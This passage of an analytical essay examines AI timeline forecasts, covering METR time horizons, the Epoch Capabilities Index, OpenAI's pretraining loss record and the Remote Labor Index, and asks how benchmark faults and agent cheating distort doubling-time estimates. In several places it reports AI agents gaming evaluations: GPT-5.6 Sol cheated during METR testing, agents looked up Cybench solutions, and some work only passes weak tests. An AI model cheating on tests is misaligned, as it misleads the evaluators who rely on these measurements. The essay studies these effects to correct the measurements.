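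The uplift method still requires estimates of the current level of uplift and its growth rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a five-month doubling time for uplift minus one. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. If the current uplift were 1.5, the date would be five months later. If it were 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would be nearly two years later. AI Futures Project found it somewhat encouraging that the three methods gave similar dates, but acknowledges that an unconscious bias toward existing views may have influenced the choice of inputs.

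The latest dates are much earlier. On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

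None of the three updates lists a finding of cheating or bad tests among its main reasons. The biggest influence in November was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

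Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for that estimate. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR and Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) used the same report to argue for much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, but Cotra had not seen the redacted parts. The measure of progress that METR did report was Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks, so it could contain those benchmarks' scoring errors.

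### Can an error in the level matter much?

The best argument for trusting the dates is that when doubling times are short, even large errors in the horizon move the dates only a little. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold error shifts the date by 12 months. The sixfold gap that METR found between test scores and maintainers' decisions on SWE-bench would shift it by nine. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies, and finds that the benchmark horizon is 33 times longer than OpenAI's at 80% reliability. If that ratio stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmark trend by 18 months, which is small compared with the decades that often separate people who disagree about AI timelines.

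The objection to this calculation is that it uses the 3.6-month doubling time to work out how far an error moves the forecast dates, although the same error may have produced the short doubling time. The newest models have the most influence on the recent slope, and audits change their horizons the most. Naam also reports that the gap he describes is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend did.

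Suppose just one of the doublings in the latest year was spurious. GPT-5.6 Sol's true horizon is then half the reported 11.3 hours. Correcting only the level delays the forecast by one doubling time, or 3.6 months. But the trend is also slower, because 2.3 real doublings in a year instead of 3.3 give a doubling time of 5.1 months. A one-month horizon is then 25 months away instead of 14. That 11-month delay is about three times the delay from correcting the level alone.

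Which argument applies depends on whether the older horizons had the same error. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports the first argument, since the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, which would shift a forecast by about six weeks over 14 months. METR's noise correction partly supports the second because it shortens the newest horizons most, but the delay is still only about five months. Only an untested error, such as badly overestimated lengths for the longest tasks, would delay the forecast dates by years.

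The November results are also evidence that the doubling was not spurious. If the true horizon had been 5.65 hours in June and had doubled every 5.1 months, the best models would have reached about 11 hours by November 20, far short of the reported working week. The faster trend predicted 29 hours, which is closer. But the working-week estimate may be inflated too if METR has overestimated the length of the new suite's tasks or missed cheating on them. The new suite has not had the years of outside scrutiny that exposed the faults in the old one.

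## Checking the revised trend against other measures

Correcting the scores removes only the faults that auditors found. A forecaster can look for the effects of the remaining faults by comparing the revised trend with other measures of AI progress. Agreement between two measures is good evidence only if their errors have different causes, because otherwise the same fault may have distorted both.

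Suppose a forecaster averages $n$ estimates of the rate of progress. Each has a standard error of $s$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The standard error of the average is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

If 59 estimates each have an error with standard deviation $s$, and the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average has a standard error of $0.71s$. Averaging just two estimates with independent errors gives about the same standard error, so adding one measure of a different kind can reduce the error more than adding dozens of benchmarks.

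| Measure | Can agents raise it by cheating? | Do broken tasks or bad tests affect it? | Can contamination affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of many benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pretraining loss (how well a model predicts text) | No | No | Yes |
| Work judged by people | Only by fooling the judge | Unclear briefs and misjudgments can | Yes |

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale of general capability, even if they never took the same tests. Epoch AI works out how hard the benchmarks are relative to one another from models that have results on several of them. It uses item response theory, a method from exam scoring. In the usual form, a model of ability $\theta$ has an expected score on benchmark $j$ of

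$$\sigma(a_j(\theta - b_j))$$

where $b_j$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply scores on it rise with ability.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. METR's time horizon showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024. The two measures overlap, so the ECI result is not fully independent support for METR's trend. The 59 benchmarks listed in the current ECI include METR's time horizons and SWE-bench Verified. They also include Cybench, on which agents looked up solutions, and FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark whose first version had errors in about two fifths of its problems. Lewis suggests that a common measurement artefact could explain the acceleration in both measures.

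Before fitting the index, Epoch AI corrects for some faults by rescaling each benchmark so that random guessing scores zero and, where the error rate is known, the highest possible score is one. For the easier tiers of the old FrontierMath, which had an error rate of 43%, a score of 40% becomes 70%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, assuming that lucky guesses are the only false passes, so it doesn't correct for cheating or weak tests. Epoch AI also takes each model's highest score across settings, which favours results inflated by luck or cheating.

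There appears to be no published version of the index without the audited benchmarks, so it is unknown whether removing them would raise or lower it. Under the formula above, the rise in the best SWE-bench Verified score from 74.9% to 80.9% adds 0.35 to $a_j(\theta - b_j)$. If the ceiling is 83.6% and the agents passed none of the flawed tasks, the true gain is 1.25, and the benchmark has been lowering the index. With the error rate of 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated before OpenAI's audit, the gain is between 0.43 and 0.58. False passes, by contrast, raise the index.

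The index covers 59 benchmarks but accepts models with as few as four scores, so a single bad score can be a quarter of the evidence for a model. A useful test would be to refit the index without SWE-bench Verified, then without all the agent benchmarks that rely on automatic tests, since those may share its faults.

The index is also a poor check on any one model's horizon. In an earlier version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 (interval 146.6 to 152.6) and GPT-5 scored 150, although METR had measured Opus 4.5's horizon at more than twice GPT-5's.

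Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that developers have trained for less heavily, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures that did accelerate rely mostly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, so developers can use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The acceleration may therefore be real but apply to fewer kinds of task than it appears to. However, WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

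### Progress inside Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic used an index of the same design. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organisation, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal and public data, so scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable.

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and that month, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

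When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been understated, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The lower figure is the fairer comparison for a trend through the best models of every company. METR's newest doubling time of about 110 days is 1.2 times as fast as the 135 days estimated for early 2025, which is within the range of METR's estimates for Anthropic but near the bottom. (The comparison is loose, because a point on an index is not a fixed number of doublings.)

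A one-off jump could account for part of the speed-up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. A forecaster who mistakes a jump for faster growth will expect the same extra gain every year.

Internal benchmarks are less exposed to contamination than public ones, but agents can still cheat on them, and outsiders can't audit the tasks. METR also noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, which can hide progress. The redactions removed evidence that could have resolved some of these doubts, including intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. The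 assessment therefore supports the view that progress sped up in the past year, but it can't confirm a particular doubling time.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one takes the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to each correct token and averages the negative logarithms:

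$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

An agent can't lower its log-perplexity by finding a hidden test or copying a solution, because there is no task to complete or environment to exploit.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record in November and proposed loss as a shared measure for AI developers. Loss is measured on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

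*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in the record, leaving out an unreleased one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In that period, the time horizons of OpenAI's models doubled more than five times, from about four minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A forecaster who had used loss to check the time-horizon trend would have wrongly concluded that the trend was spurious.

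Loss didn't reflect that progress because most of it came after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among open-weight models with the same loss, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight models' scores (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov was unsure whether this would hold for the leading closed models.

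The sevenfold ratio is also high in large part because progress in the earlier period was so slow. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, part of the 2026 fall is progress that would otherwise have come earlier. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 over the three and a half years from GPT-4 to about September 2026 averages roughly 0.04 a year, about a quarter of the recent rate. Forecasting at the recent rate means assuming that OpenAI will keep finding gains like these after it has caught up.

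This measure could also be flawed. The set of code is small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the record may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden earlier progress and made the later fall look more abrupt. Contamination could also lower the loss if later models trained on code that resembles the test set.

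Loss departed from its trend, but ECI and METR's own capability index, MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a December 5 note in which METR proposes an explanation. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model that predicts text better may gain less than expected when it can reason at length.

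The reported accelerations also began at different times: April 2024 for ECI, October 2024 for METR's horizons, October 2025 for Anthropic's index and February 2026 for OpenAI's loss. They are therefore not the same event. They still make it less likely that false passes on agent benchmarks explain all the recent progress, because loss also improved and false passes cannot affect it.

### Work judged by people

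The Remote Labor Index gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. The score is the share of projects on which people judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

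Lenient judging can't explain this rise unless the judges became more lenient. Even if every success in 2025 was a false pass, the judges wrongly accepted only 2.5% of inadequate work. At that rate, the true score in 2026 would still be 39.8%. The more serious possibility is that newer agents produce bad work that looks better. A client may accept software that runs well in a demonstration and miss a fault that appears a month later, just as a patch that fails on an unusual input can pass weak tests.

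The scores allow a rough check on the doubling time. In METR's success curve, each doubling of a model's horizon adds about 0.6 to the logarithm of its odds of success on a given task. A rise in score from 2.5% to 41.3% adds 3.3 to that logarithm, which equals 5.5 doublings in 13 months, or one every 2.4 months. Using the 21% scores instead of 41.3% gives 3.9 doublings, or one every 3.3 months.

Nobody knows whether freelance projects follow METR's curve, so these numbers can't replace its doubling time of 3.6 months, but they are useful for testing a slower trend. With a seven-month doubling time, each doubling would have to add about 1.8, three times METR's average, to produce the rise to 41.3%, and about 1.3 to produce even the rise to 21%. The Remote Labor Index therefore favours the faster trend, using tasks that METR did not choose and without METR's automatic scoring. However, it is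 not fully independent of ECI, because Epoch AI includes it in that index.

The models did poorly on METR's judgment tasks, such as designing new AI evaluations, which suggests that the trend does not fully cover this kind of work. MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America, explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

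These results cover only one round of testing, so they can't show whether judgment is improving slowly or quickly. Counting only useful evaluations also misses partial progress, since models could improve a great deal before producing one that METR would use. If METR repeats the tasks and grades how close each attempt came, it will have a second trend to compare with the one for coding. Until then, forecasters have good reason to doubt that agents with a one-month coding horizon can do a month of research work, but the results don't justify changing the coding trend's doubling time.

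### Was METR's judgment of GPT-5.6 Sol circular?

In June 2026, METR could only place GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon between 11 hours and more than 270 hours, because the model had cheated. METR therefore relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores to conclude that it was not far beyond the best other models. But an audit may revise that trend, and cheating may have inflated the other scores.

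No plausible revision of the trend would make a 270-hour horizon an expected result. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours four months earlier. Over those four months, a seven-month doubling time gives an increase to 18 hours, and a 3.6-month doubling time gives an increase to 26. Reaching 270 hours would have required a doubling about every four weeks. The result would still be unexpected if an audit changed the doubling time by a third or halved Opus 4.6's horizon.

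The trend can't rule out a sudden jump in capability. It shows that a jump would be unusual, but evaluators test new models partly to find out whether something unusual has happened. Only one part of METR's argument, the scores on other benchmarks, bears directly on whether a jump occurred. Cheating is a smaller problem for these scores than saturation. It usually raises scores, so if a model's scores are unremarkable despite possible cheating, its ability without cheating is probably unremarkable too. Saturation can hide a jump, because a model far beyond its predecessors gains only a few points on a benchmark that they had nearly solved. METR did not name the benchmarks, so readers can't tell how much room for improvement was left on them.

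Combining the trend's prediction with a measurement becomes circular if the forecaster then adds the result to the trend as a new data point. Suppose the trend predicts 26 hours, with a standard error of one doubling, and the forecaster combines this with METR's estimate of 71 hours, which excludes the cheating runs. The interval on that estimate is 13 to 11,400 hours, or a standard error of about 2.5 doublings. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared standard error gives about 30 hours, with 86% of the weight on the trend. Thirty hours might be a sensible guess about the model, but adding it to the trend would mostly count the old trend as evidence for itself.

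To avoid this, a forecaster can fit the trend without the disputed model, use it to predict that model's result, and compare the prediction only with measurements that were not used in the fit. If every available measurement is too uncertain, the forecaster should leave the model off the chart. OpenAI's loss record would have been a useful additional measurement in June if it had been public, because cheating could not have affected it. It would have shown whether the base model was an unusually large improvement, but not what reinforcement learning added afterwards.
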